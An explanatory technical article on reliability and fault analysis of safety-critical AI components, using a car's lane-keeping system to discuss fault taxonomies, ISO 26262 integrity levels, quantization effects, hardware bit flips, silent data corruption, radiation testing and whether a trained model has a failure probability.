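# Reliability and fault analysis of safety-critical AI hardware and software components during development

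## What it means for an AI component to fail

Reliability and fault analysis is the part of engineering that works out how a product can go wrong before people depend on it. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, estimate how often each failure will happen, and trace its effect on the whole product. Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial machines have long done this for electronics, under safety standards specific to each industry. A trained model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples and that stays fixed once in use. It is harder to analyse because it can give a wrong answer even when every transistor and line of code works as designed. The analysis covers accidents and inadequate performance, while deliberate attacks belong to security engineering.

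### A lane-keeping system

In a car that keeps itself in its lane on a motorway, a camera behind the windscreen photographs the road many times a second. An AI chip runs a trained model on each picture to locate the left and right lane lines. A steering controller compares their positions with the car's course and signals the steering motor to make a small correction. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, analysed a generic design of this type for the US road-safety agency and identified five vehicle-level hazards, including too little steering correction, too much of it, and interference with the car's other systems.

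Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a system as anything that interacts with other things across a boundary, and a component as a smaller system inside it. A car is a system, its lane-keeping function is a component, and the chip is a component of that function. Analysts stop subdividing when a component's internal structure no longer interests them. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, defines a system more strictly. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) requires a system to link at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator, the part that moves something.

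Neither definition specifies where a trained model ends. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) groups the model with the software and hardware that run it, so that safety engineers can set targets for them as one part. That part is the AI component, which in the car consists of the trained model, the code that resizes each picture and tidies the output, and the chip.

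### From fault to failure

Avizienis and colleagues distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. A failure is an event in which a component's external behavior departs from what it should be. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or suspected cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant. For example, a defective memory cell causes no error until the chip stores something in it.

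Suppose a particle of radiation strikes the chip's memory and flips one bit of a stored weight, a number set during training, so that an 8-bit weight of 5 becomes 69. The strike is the fault, and the wrong weight is the error. The next time the model runs, it multiplies part of the picture by 69, and the wrong result spreads through the later layers. If the model then places the right-hand lane line half a metre from its true position, the AI component has failed.

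ISO treats a failure at component level as a fault at the level of the item, its term for the vehicle function under analysis. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, describes a repeating chain in which a fault activates an error, the error propagates to a failure, and the failure causes the next fault. In a car, for example, a failed component gives the steering controller a bad input, the controller computes the wrong correction, and the car drifts across the lane line. Whether anyone is harmed depends on what is in the next lane, which is why ISO counts only some item-level failures as hazards.

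Any link can break. Had the strike flipped the lowest bit instead, the weight would have gone from 5 to 4 and the lane line might not have moved by a pixel. Avizienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside, and engineers call this disappearance masking. (A small trap in the vocabulary: engineers who flip bits on purpose, to see what happens, usually call the flip itself the fault. They have drawn the boundary around the model and left the memory cell outside it.)

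A component can also fail while meeting its specification. In the taxonomy of Avizienis and colleagues, a service fails when it breaks its specification or when the specification described the function badly. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of the manual for a safety-analysis tool, likewise distinguishes performing a function "as required" from performing it "as specified". The distinction matters for AI components. Nobody can write down everything a lane line may look like, for example, which is a large part of the reason for using a trained model.

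### Three kinds of cause

An AI component can fail for very different reasons. The car industry's specification for AI, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), names random hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies.

The particle strike is a random hardware fault. Nobody can predict which chip it will hit or when, but Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* notes that such faults follow a probability distribution across many chips. Engineers can therefore give them a rate.

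A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or code. For example, if a programmer writes the resizing code for one camera and the factory fits another with a different picture width, every picture in every car of that build will be distorted. ISO classes all software faults and some hardware faults as systematic. A second identical chip gives no protection because, according to the chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, both copies would behave in the same faulty way. The fault can be removed only by changing the design or the process.

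In the remaining kind of case, called a performance insufficiency, the trained model's output is wrong even though nothing has broken and the code is as designed. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) looked for such cases in a generic motorway system that drives by itself but can ask the driver to take over. They listed 59 conditions that could cause its sensors, algorithms or other parts to perform poorly, including ten for the camera. For example, the camera may miss lane markings covered by dirt or snow, or hidden by reflections or shadows. The study involved no simulation or road testing, so the list shows what might happen but not how often.

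The standard term for such a condition is "triggering condition". *STEAM & MoSAFE*, a 2023 paper on errors in driving automation, describes it as a combination of circumstances that activates an insufficiency and produces a hazardous output. This fits the fault-error-failure chain well. The model's weakness in low sun behaves like a dormant fault, and the sun activates it.

The boundary with systematic faults is less clear than the three labels suggest. Pai points out that a trained model that no longer learns is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same picture, right or wrong. A mistake that recurs whenever its conditions recur is the hallmark of a systematic fault. The remedy differs, however. A programmer can find and correct the line of code that resizes pictures wrongly, whereas a trained model contains no line that determines where lane markings go in low sun,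 and retraining it to fix one picture may change its answers to others. The standards also overlap. ISO 26262 treats specification mistakes as systematic faults, while ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers insufficient specifications as well as insufficient performance. If a lane detector's designers specified too short a range, the problem could be handled under either standard, or under neither.

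A harder case is a model that is wrong only in the version the car runs. Engineers commonly train a model with 32-bit numbers and then quantize it, which means rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits so that it fits on a small chip. In *Recti-Q* (2026), rounding to 4 bits made a negligible difference to image classifiers on standard test pictures. On sketches, which the researchers had kept out of training, one classifier's accuracy fell from 68.59% to 64.57%. That was the largest drop for any pairing of model and picture style, and the next two were about 1.3 points each. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) reports two models of identical architecture that scored alike at full precision but differed by up to 25% once quantized. The researchers were looking for such a pair, so the result shows what can happen but is little evidence of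 the usual loss.

Even without rounding, the processor can affect a network's output. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reviews work by Schlögl and colleagues, who ran the same trained network on different processors and got outputs that differed in a regular, hardware-dependent way. The differences could change the predicted label, though the researchers showed this on images they had crafted to sit near a decision boundary.

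Suppose a 32-bit lane detector finds a worn marking but its 4-bit version misses it, and no hardware has broken. If the conversion software applied a wrong scale factor, the cause is an ordinary systematic fault. If it rounded exactly as designed, the miss is a performance insufficiency of the deployed component. The development process then also has a systematic fault, because someone approved the component on evidence about a different one. The August 2024 draft of ISO's AI specification has an annex clause on the target execution environment, which includes an item headed "Analysis for differences". If the chip and its software count as part of the AI component, a test of the 32-bit model on a workstation is also a test of a different component.

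Engineers often split the work along these lines. BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example for a traffic-sign detector. The example covers only functional insufficiencies and assumes that somebody else handles random hardware failures and systematic faults in the platform. The division is practical, but it can leave a problem that neither team handles, as can happen with a quantized model.

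### Reliable is not the same as safe

Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A system can have either property without the other.

When lane markings disappear, a common strategy is to follow the vehicle ahead. A component that is specified to do this, and does it for ten years without a lapse, is perfectly reliable. It would also follow a drunk driver across the road, and a more dependable chip would not prevent that. The 2020 study by Becker and colleagues raises a similar case.

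Reliability can be stated for a component under given conditions, but safety depends on the system around it. A lane keeper that switches itself off several times an hour is unreliable. It may still be safe if it chimes several seconds before each shutdown and the driver is watching the road, since the driver can steer. In a car without a steering wheel, every shutdown of the same component is dangerous. A component maker who does not know the car therefore cannot determine alone whether the component is safe.

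### Failure rates and integrity levels

For random hardware faults, engineers work with a failure rate, written λ: the probability density of failure divided by the probability of having survived so far. Roughly, it is the chance per hour that a part still working now will fail. The usual unit is the FIT, short for "failures in time", and one FIT is one failure per billion hours. Tools such as the one Ansys sells assume that λ stays constant, which ignores wear. The probability that a part survives t hours is then

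R(t) = e^(−λt).

A hypothetical chip rated at 100 FIT, or λ = 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, has about a 0.08% chance of failing over 8,000 hours of driving. But a million cars with one such chip each, driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate 400 million hours and about 40 chip failures annually.

Programming mistakes have no such rate, so standards require more careful development where the consequences are worse. The required level of care is called an integrity level, or in aviation a development assurance level (DAL). Pai explains how DALs are used alongside quantitative safety objectives, which cap the average probability of an unwanted event. For a minor effect, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, the cap is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or a million FIT. In conventional aircraft, engineers have allocated and verified these caps only for hardware. Pai expects regulators to want them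 for AI components as well, though it is disputed whether a trained model has a failure probability in the same sense.

Automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. QM, for "quality management", is below A, and the functional-safety standard adds no requirements of its own there. Analysts grade each hazard by severity (S1 to S3), by how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous (exposure, E1 to E4), and by how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (controllability, C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest). The standard uses a table to convert these grades to a level, but adding the three numbers gives the same result: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

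Suppose analysts rate a high-speed lane departure S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. The result is ASIL B if a driver can easily correct it (C1), but ASIL D if nobody is able to steer (C3). The same component must therefore meet different safety requirements in different cars. In a 2018 study, Becker and colleagues assigned C3 to highly automated vehicles because nobody would be able to steer. They also doubted that drivers of partly automated cars always pay attention. One experiment they cite found that distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, while other research found that drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres in the shorter time and 280 metres in the longer.

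An ASIL mainly sets how rigorously a component must be developed, along with numerical targets for random hardware failures. Because it grades malfunctions, a QM grade is poor evidence that an AI component is harmless. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hands-off driving feature whose perception software wrongly judges the road suitable and invites the driver to let go of the wheel, although nothing has malfunctioned electrically. The paper grades unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car, yet its separate analysis of insufficiencies rates the same situation S2 for severity and C2 for controllability. The QM grade is open to challenge, since S2 with C2 gives QM only at the two lowest exposure classes. The paper also assumes, for the sake of the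 example, that the remaining risk is too high. Even so, its main point, that a feature can endanger people without any fault that an ASIL was meant to control, holds whichever grade is right.

### What exists to analyse in each phase

Companies develop AI components in overlapping phases that differ between companies, but the material available to an analyst grows roughly as follows.

| Phase | What exists | What an analyst can examine in the lane-keeping system |
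|---|---|---|
| Concept | Intended functions, assumptions, driving situations | What happens if the car steers too little, too much or not at all |
| Architecture | Blocks, interfaces, safety requirements for each block | What the controller does with a late or missing lane position |
| Detailed design | Circuit descriptions, model structure, data requirements | Which memories lack protection; which road types the data must include |
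| Implementation | Code, trained weights, quantized model, first chips | How the model responds to real pictures and to flipped bits |
| Integration | Camera, AI component, controller and car working together | Whether a wrong lane position becomes a wrong movement |
| Operation | Vehicles in use, field data, returned parts | Which failures occur, and on which roads |

Safety analysis can begin in the concept phase, before there is a product to inspect. Analysts in the 2018 lane-centering study derived 48 unsafe control actions from a generic design, such as failing to command a correction towards the intended path. Analyzing performance insufficiencies at this stage requires more detail than functional-safety analysis, which can begin without naming any technology. In their 2020 study, Becker and colleagues had to specify the types of sensor and sketch the main algorithms before they could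 consider what might make either perform inadequately.

Later phases also introduce problems that could not exist in earlier ones. According to the 2020 study, choosing a particular camera or radar can create new limitations, and the analysis may then need repeating. Quantizing a trained model can have the same effect. Avizienis and colleagues count every modification in service as development, so an over-the-air update that replaces the lane detector's weights sends the component back to an earlier row of the table.

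## How a hardware fault in an AI chip reaches the output

Random hardware faults have the same physical causes in an AI chip as in any other chip. Engineers have studied those causes for decades, but they are less familiar with how a fault reaches an AI chip's output. The chip multiplies and adds numbers, often billions of times per image, and most of the individual results matter very little. Many errors therefore disappear before they reach the output, but some do reach it, and the size of the original fault is a poor predictor of which ones will.

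### Physical causes

When a fast particle passes through silicon, it can leave enough electric charge to change a stored bit. This does not damage the circuit, and the next write restores the bit, so engineers call it a soft error. Near the ground and at cruising altitude, the particles are mostly neutrons that cosmic rays knock out of atoms in the air. In low orbit, protons are the main concern.

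Manufacturing leaves defects, such as a thin wire or a weak transistor, that may pass the factory's tests and cause errors only at a certain temperature or load. Ageing produces similar faults in chips that had no defects when made. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how voltage stress shifts the threshold at which a transistor switches, so signals take longer to cross the circuit and some arrive after the clock tick that should have collected them. Designers leave a timing margin for this delay. In their example of a conventional analysis, Li and colleagues assume 15% for ageing and 5% for random differences between transistors. Running the chip faster or at a lower voltage reduces that margin.

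A chip with too little timing margin is at risk of error only in calculations that use the slowest paths through its circuit, and the input numbers determine which paths a calculation uses. An aged chip can therefore process one picture correctly and get the next one wrong. The error looks like a performance insufficiency, and an engineer may have to run the same picture on a healthy chip to tell the difference.

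### Inside an AI accelerator

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. Omland, Peng and colleagues describe the usual chip design in *API-based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN-Accelerators*. The design centres on systolic arrays, which are grids of small units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Large memories hold the whole model, and small caches beside each array hold the few numbers in use. Control logic determines which numbers go where and when.

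Designers protect these parts unevenly. An error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the chip repair a flipped bit, adds little area to a large memory. Protecting thousands of tiny caches and multipliers the same way would take up space that could be used to make the chip faster. Omland and colleagues explain that designers protect these smaller parts less because they expect neural networks to tolerate some errors.

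In the lane detector, a flipped bit in a stored weight would affect every picture until the weight was reloaded. ECC normally prevents this, but *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip most often used to train models) whose memory changed one bit of a saved number without triggering ECC.

A bit flip in a cache beside the array does less damage because the chip soon replaces the corrupted number. In a simplified example by Omland and colleagues, the flip affects at most two small blocks of the output matrix, and none if it occurs after the number's last use. Later layers of the network then combine the wrong values with many correct ones.

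A permanent defect in a multiplier corrupts running totals repeatedly, unlike a soft error, which corrupts one. Lei and colleagues traced one such defect to a single matrix unit. In an output of 768 by 2,048 numbers, the errors mostly appeared in runs of four at regular intervals. Other circuits in the same part of the chip processed identical inputs correctly.

Control faults can do the most damage. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in a gate-by-gate model of a data-centre GPU running 63 small test programs. A control fault that escaped detection often corrupted 20–75% of one processor core's output, because it disrupted the scheduling of whole tasks. Each fault in the arithmetic units usually corrupted much less, but those units take up most of the chip and so account for most of the possible faults. Across all the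 simulations, about 28,000 cases ended in a hang or a detected error and 25,000 in silent data corruption. In a lane keeper, a hang stops the lane position from arriving, which a simple timer can catch.

Half of the corrupted values in that study were zeros. Tung and colleagues attribute this largely to control faults that stopped a calculation from running, so the output memory kept its initial zeros. A lane detector that reuses its memory might instead be left with numbers from the previous image, and its result would look plausible but be slightly out of date.

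### What one flipped bit does to a number

The damage from a flipped bit depends on how the chip stores numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode an integer E, and 23 bits for a fraction f. Its value is normally

(−1)^s × 2^(E−127) × (1 + f).

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent field E is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and the fraction f is zero. Flipping the top exponent bit changes E to 11111110, or 254, so the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Any sum that includes this weight is then useless unless the input multiplied by it is zero.

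An 8-bit integer format stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 1/128, the chip stores 0.5 as 64, or 01000000. Flipping the sign bit gives 11000000, or −64, so the weight becomes −0.5. This is a serious error for one weight, but it is the largest that a single bit flip in the stored number can cause.

| Format | Bits | A weight of 0.5 after the worst single flip |
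|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 32 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| bfloat16 (eight exponent bits) | 16 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 16-bit floating point (five exponent bits) | 16 | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | 8 | −0.5 |

Only one of the 32 bits in the floating-point weight is this dangerous. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the weight to 1, and flipping any of the other six shrinks it to 0.125 or less. A flip in the fraction gives at most 0.75. Most flips in a random bit-flip test will therefore be harmless, and the dangerous bit will be hard to detect from the average result.

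This is a good reason to prefer integers, or at least a format with a small exponent, in a component that must tolerate soft errors. Experiments described in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) also support this choice, because flipping exponent bits while training a LLaMA language model in bfloat16 made the finished model worse. However, a corrupted integer can be harder to detect. A range check easily catches a weight of 10^38, because no correct weight comes near it, but would miss −64, which is an ordinary 8-bit weight. Rounding to 8 bits can also reduce accuracy, as with the quantized models described earlier.

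The example also describes memory faults better than logic faults. When Tung and colleagues simulated permanent logic faults, exponent bits were the least affected. Infinities and "not a number" values made up 1.01% of corruptions, and single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the remaining nonzero corruptions. If ECC already covers a chip's memories, changing the number format will remove less of the risk than the table suggests.

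### Do neural networks tolerate faults by nature?

Omland and colleagues simulated one random bit flip in the chip's small caches during every run of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, over about 24,800 pictures per chip design. The share of correct answers fell by between 0.76 and 1.12 percentage points, or about one fewer correct answer for every hundred flips.

To turn this into a failure rate, they separate the chance that a fault occurs from the chance that it then matters. When faults are rare,

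λ_failure ≈ λ_fault × P(wrong output | fault).

If a chip's caches suffered bit flips at 1,000 FIT and 1% of them changed the answer, the chip would give wrong answers at 10 FIT. This equals 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the limit that Omland and colleagues give for safety-critical car functions. Masking reduces the error rate about a hundredfold in this example, but with the same masking, a chip with 100,000 FIT of bit flips would still exceed the limit.

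Ordinary arithmetic on the chip masks some faults. An 8-bit chip adds its products in a 32-bit register called an accumulator, then shrinks the total to 8 bits for the next layer. Suppose the total is 12,800 and the chip divides by 256, giving 50. Flipping any one of the seven lowest bits changes the total by at most 64, and rounding removes the difference. Flipping bit 20 adds about a million, but the chip limits the error by clipping the result to 127, the largest signed 8-bit value. Flipping the sign bit gives −128 after clipping, which the usual next step, a function called ReLU, replaces with zero.

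The network's structure also masks some faults. Several features may support the same answer, so one wrong value may not change it. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a small change in the scores doesn't change the output unless the top two classes were nearly tied.

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, measured how well this works in an 8-bit accelerator. They simulated the chip at register-transfer level, the detailed description from which engineers build the circuit, and ran three small networks on it. For each test picture, they recorded a run without faults, then repeated it with one bit flipped in a random register at a random clock cycle. They counted an error as critical if the network chose a different class than in the fault-free run. Accumulators were the most vulnerable registers,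 with the following worst cases.

| Network and pictures | Accuracy without faults | Highest chance that a flip changed the class |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, small colour photographs | 70.8% | about 30% |

Flips in 8-bit registers rarely changed the predicted class. Jonckers and colleagues explain the difference by the range of values a register can hold and how long it holds them. An accumulator has 32 bits and keeps its total while many products are added. They attribute the tenfold improvement from the three-layer network to LeNet to redundancy in the larger design. They think the poor result on photographs comes from lower accuracy, which leaves smaller gaps between the scores of the winning class and the next. This is plausible, but the images and the accuracy both changed,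 so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The percentages assume that a flip has already occurred in that register. The design has one accumulator per column but several registers at every crossing of the grid, so accumulators could be the most vulnerable registers and still cause a minority of failures. The networks are also far smaller than any that would be used to steer a car. The result that carries over best is that, on the same chip, the chance that a flip in the worst register mattered varied about twelvefold with the network and its task. A chip maker therefore cannot state a single masking factor for all customers.

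A hardware fault can change a classifier's scores without changing the class it chooses. In LeNet on handwritten digits, almost 18% of bit flips in one group of registers changed the network's scores but hardly ever its answer, and Jonckers and colleagues count those flips as non-critical. A lane detector that outputs a position in metres doesn't choose a class, so every change in its output reaches the steering controller. Whether the change matters depends on its size and on what the controller does with it.

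Li and colleagues found that language models are much more sensitive to errors in calculations followed by a normalization step, which rescales a whole group of values together, than to errors in other calculations. Even a few large errors there can severely degrade the model. A plausible reason is that a single huge value changes the common scale and shrinks all the other values in the group. Many image models also use normalization, but often with a scale fixed during training, which one bad value cannot change.

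Neural networks mask most small, isolated errors, but they are much less effective at masking a control fault that wipes out half a layer or a defect that recurs with every image.

### Silent corruption in data centres

The best recent field evidence comes from ByteDance's data centres, where Lei and colleagues ran an automatic checker on large language model training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. The checker looked for suspicious results and confirmed them by comparing repeated calculations bit by bit. It found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. All 18 were reproducible on the same GPUs, so Lei and colleagues classed them as permanent faults.

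Dividing incidents by hours gives about 500 FIT, but this estimate is unreliable because some GPUs produced more than one incident and the checker tested only a sample of the calculations. Incidents also fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, as operators removed faulty chips.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs at the same company. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the cases, another quarter appeared within two months, a further 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% only after about a year. The vendor's analysis pointed to electrical resistance that drifts in heavily used circuits, so a constant failure rate is a poor model for such chips.

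Ordinary monitoring did not reveal the defects, because temperatures, clock speeds and ECC counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Some chips made errors only in one number format, or only when the inputs fell within a certain range. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the job that had first raised suspicion, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as 10⁻⁶% of the time. Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. In a comparison by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's diagnostics caught two of eight faulty machines, but this was a hard test because all eight had already passed an earlier screening.

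Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source because ECC protects it, but the bit flip that Lei and colleagues traced came from ECC-protected memory. This was one of eight cases, so memory may be a minor source, but an analyst should not set its contribution to zero.

### AI chips in particle beams

To measure the effect of radiation, engineers put a chip in a particle beam and count errors. They divide the number of errors by the number of particles per square centimetre to get an effective target area, called the cross-section. Multiplying the cross-section by the natural particle flux gives a failure rate.

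*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports how often proton radiation caused silent errors in Google's Trillium chip, which the company is considering for data centres in orbit. While running a transformer, the type of network behind language models, the chip silently corrupted a result about once per 14 to 20 rad of proton dose, a cross-section of 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm². Most of these errors came from the logic and the on-chip memory. At an expected 150 rad per year behind shielding, each chip would have about nine silent corruptions a year, or about a million FIT (failures per billion hours). Google puts that at roughly one per 3 million inferences, assuming one inference per second, and considers it probably acceptable for running models.

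A count of events leaves out how long each one lasts. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, recorded every answer from an image classifier running on a programmable chip in a proton beam. In one series of 100 pictures, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although no picture contained a bird. The answers kept arriving at the normal pace, and the system log, power readings and a memory test run beforehand showed nothing unusual. The wrong answers continued for about 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 25 metres, and stopped only when the test procedure reloaded the accelerator on schedule.

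The same test produced one other silent corruption and seven interruptions that required anything from a process restart to a power cycle. All nine events occurred when a wider beam also covered the board's memory, which had no ECC. Faults in the memory may have caused them, but accumulated radiation could also have contributed, because the wider beam was used later in the campaign. Two silent corruptions are too few to estimate a useful rate, and the records of answers were sparsest at the beam energies where the corruptions occurred.

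### From data centres and orbit to cars and aircraft

A neutron beam matches the radiation that cars and aircraft encounter more closely than a proton beam does. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a neutron test in which researchers streamed images of handwritten digits to a small neural network on a programmable chip. The longest test of a single configuration lasted more than 27 hours. The researchers calculated the cross-section from the bits that flipped in the chip's memory.

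Trillium's error rates on the ground and in the air can be roughly estimated from Google's proton cross-section, using the common working assumption that energetic neutrons upset the chip about as often as protons do. Typical reference values are 13 energetic neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level and about 6,000 at an airliner's cruising altitude. Multiplying these by the cross-section gives about 100 FIT on the ground and 45,000 FIT in the air, compared with a million in orbit. The ground figure may be somewhat high. At 100 FIT, the 35 million hours that Lei and colleagues monitored should have included three or four soft errors that corrupted a result. They found none, though they monitored different chips and their checking was partial. A car's AI chip is also much smaller than Trillium, so fewer particles would hit it. These estimates show that altitude greatly affects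 the error rate, but they are too crude to use in a safety case.

Data-centre failure rates transfer even less well to cars. Data-centre GPUs are large, run hot and work almost without pause, while a car's chip goes through frosts, vibration and thousands of cold starts. But the age at which many defects appeared should worry car makers. A GPU that works continuously for a year accumulates about 8,800 hours, slightly more than the 8,000 hours of driving used earlier to illustrate a car's failure rate. Passing a factory test does not show that a chip will still calculate correctly near the end of that period. The same kinds of fault should also occur in cars, because the arithmetic circuits are similar. These faults are permanent and depend on the data, and temperature sensors and ECC do not detect them.

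Data-centre faults can also reach a car through the model's weights. According to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, a permanent GPU fault during training can distort the weights without a visible anomaly in the training curve. Every car would then receive the same distorted model, even if its own chips were healthy. Testing the finished model on images can reveal the damage if enough images are affected, but by then the problem looks like any other performance insufficiency.

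The radiation rate in aircraft also changes with space weather. *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule* (Thompson, 2026) reports on research that found extreme solar storms could significantly increase electronic faults in flight. The researchers cite the grounding of Airbus A320s in 2025, after a flight-computer fault linked to solar radiation. That computer was not an AI chip, but the same radiation can cause faults in AI chips. Aviation's quantitative safety objectives are averages, and a fault rate averaged over years can be acceptably low even if most of the faults occur within a few hours, on every aircraft in the affected region at once.

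## Whether a trained model has a failure probability

Random hardware faults occur at some rate, but a trained model on a fault-free chip will miss the same lane line in the same picture every time. It therefore isn't obvious what "the probability that the model fails" means. This matters because a system safety assessment combines the failure probabilities of components, so somebody has to decide what number to enter for the model.

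### Why aviation gives software no failure rate

DO-178C, the aviation industry's main software guideline, states that developing software to a given assurance level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate." *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) defends this position. Metal corrodes and cracks, and manufactured parts vary slightly, but software does not wear out in a comparable way. Engineers who hold this view give a program a reliability of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it contains a mistake, which should be fixed.

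Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But a flight computer receives inputs from an unpredictable world, and a mistake stays dormant until an input triggers it. Failures therefore occur at random times although nothing in the program is random. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, also accepts statistical reasoning about software and recommends probabilistic testing.

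Conventional software might contain no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good development practice is evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults, but is little evidence for any particular failure rate. Nobody expects a lane detector to be perfect, and its developers release it knowing that it made errors on the test images. Once a model has given a wrong answer on an image from its intended use, its probability of perfection is zero, however carefully its developers built it.

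Test coverage, one of the usual checks on software, also stops working for neural networks. Testers of avionics code measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

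Some trained models might still be correct in the old sense. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces a slower algorithm. When an algorithm already defines the right answer and the inputs are a few numbers, engineers could in principle compare the network with the algorithm over the whole input range. They can't do this for pictures of roads because there is no such algorithm to compare against.

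### Pai's argument

Pai argues that a trained model does have a failure probability, in three steps:

1. A fixed model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so its answer to that input is always right or always wrong.
2. In use, inputs arrive with some distribution. Each input x has a probability Pr(x), its share of all inputs in the long run.
3. The long-run share of wrong answers is therefore fixed as well, and this share is the model's failure probability.

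As a formula,

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) Pr(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Imagine a model that only ever receives four pictures, which make up 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% of its inputs. If it is wrong on the last two, its failure probability is 10%. Chance enters only through which picture comes next.

Machine-learning researchers already use this quantity, which they call the generalisation error under zero-one loss. A loss is a number that expresses how bad an answer is, and the generalisation error is the average loss over all inputs. Zero-one loss, the simplest kind, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the share of wrong answers, which is the sum above.

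Pai proves this for two-class decisions, such as whether an image contains a "no entry" sign on an airfield. If a model instead estimates a lane position in metres, engineers must choose what error to tolerate, say 20 centimetres, and the failure probability depends on their choice.

The equivalence lets safety engineers use results from learning theory. Pai applies Hoeffding's inequality, under which the probability that the error rate measured on n independent test images differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Getting within 0.012 of the true rate with 99.9% probability takes 26,393 images. That is precise enough for Pai's sign detector, which is allowed to miss about one image in ten because a later step combines several images. Getting within 0.0001 would take about 380 million. Pai calls the inequality pessimistic. Other methods need fewer images but make more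 assumptions.

The first step rests on the unstated assumption that the model has no memory. Pai's network processes one image at a time, whereas a lane keeper that smooths its output over several images can respond differently to the same image. Daniels and Tudor raise this problem for ordinary software. In their example, a program works 65,535 times and then fails because its counter overflows. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that they have not defined a proper trial. A trial needs a known starting state, and its chance of failure must not depend on earlier trials. For the lane keeper, a trial could be a whole drive that starts with the memory cleared. The lane keeper then has a failure probability, but a test campaign yields far fewer trials, because thousands of images count as one.

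### Can a model be correct and still make errors?

SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation of aviation's draft machine-learning guideline from August 2025, describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". It treats only the supporting hardware as random. This seems to contradict Pai's conclusion, but the same slide calls for a performance-based approach with thresholds and "error acceptance", which would make little sense if a correct model never made errors.

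The two statements are compatible if "correct" describes the model as a whole and "error" describes a single answer. Suppose a requirement allows a sign detector to miss 10% of images. A model that misses 8% is correct in the sense that it meets the requirement, even though each miss is an error. The committee and Pai then disagree less than their wording suggests, because nobody can judge such a model correct without estimating what Pai calls its failure probability. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, European regulators similarly want evidence that a model meets its requirements at "a specified level of performance", together with numerical bounds on how well it generalises.

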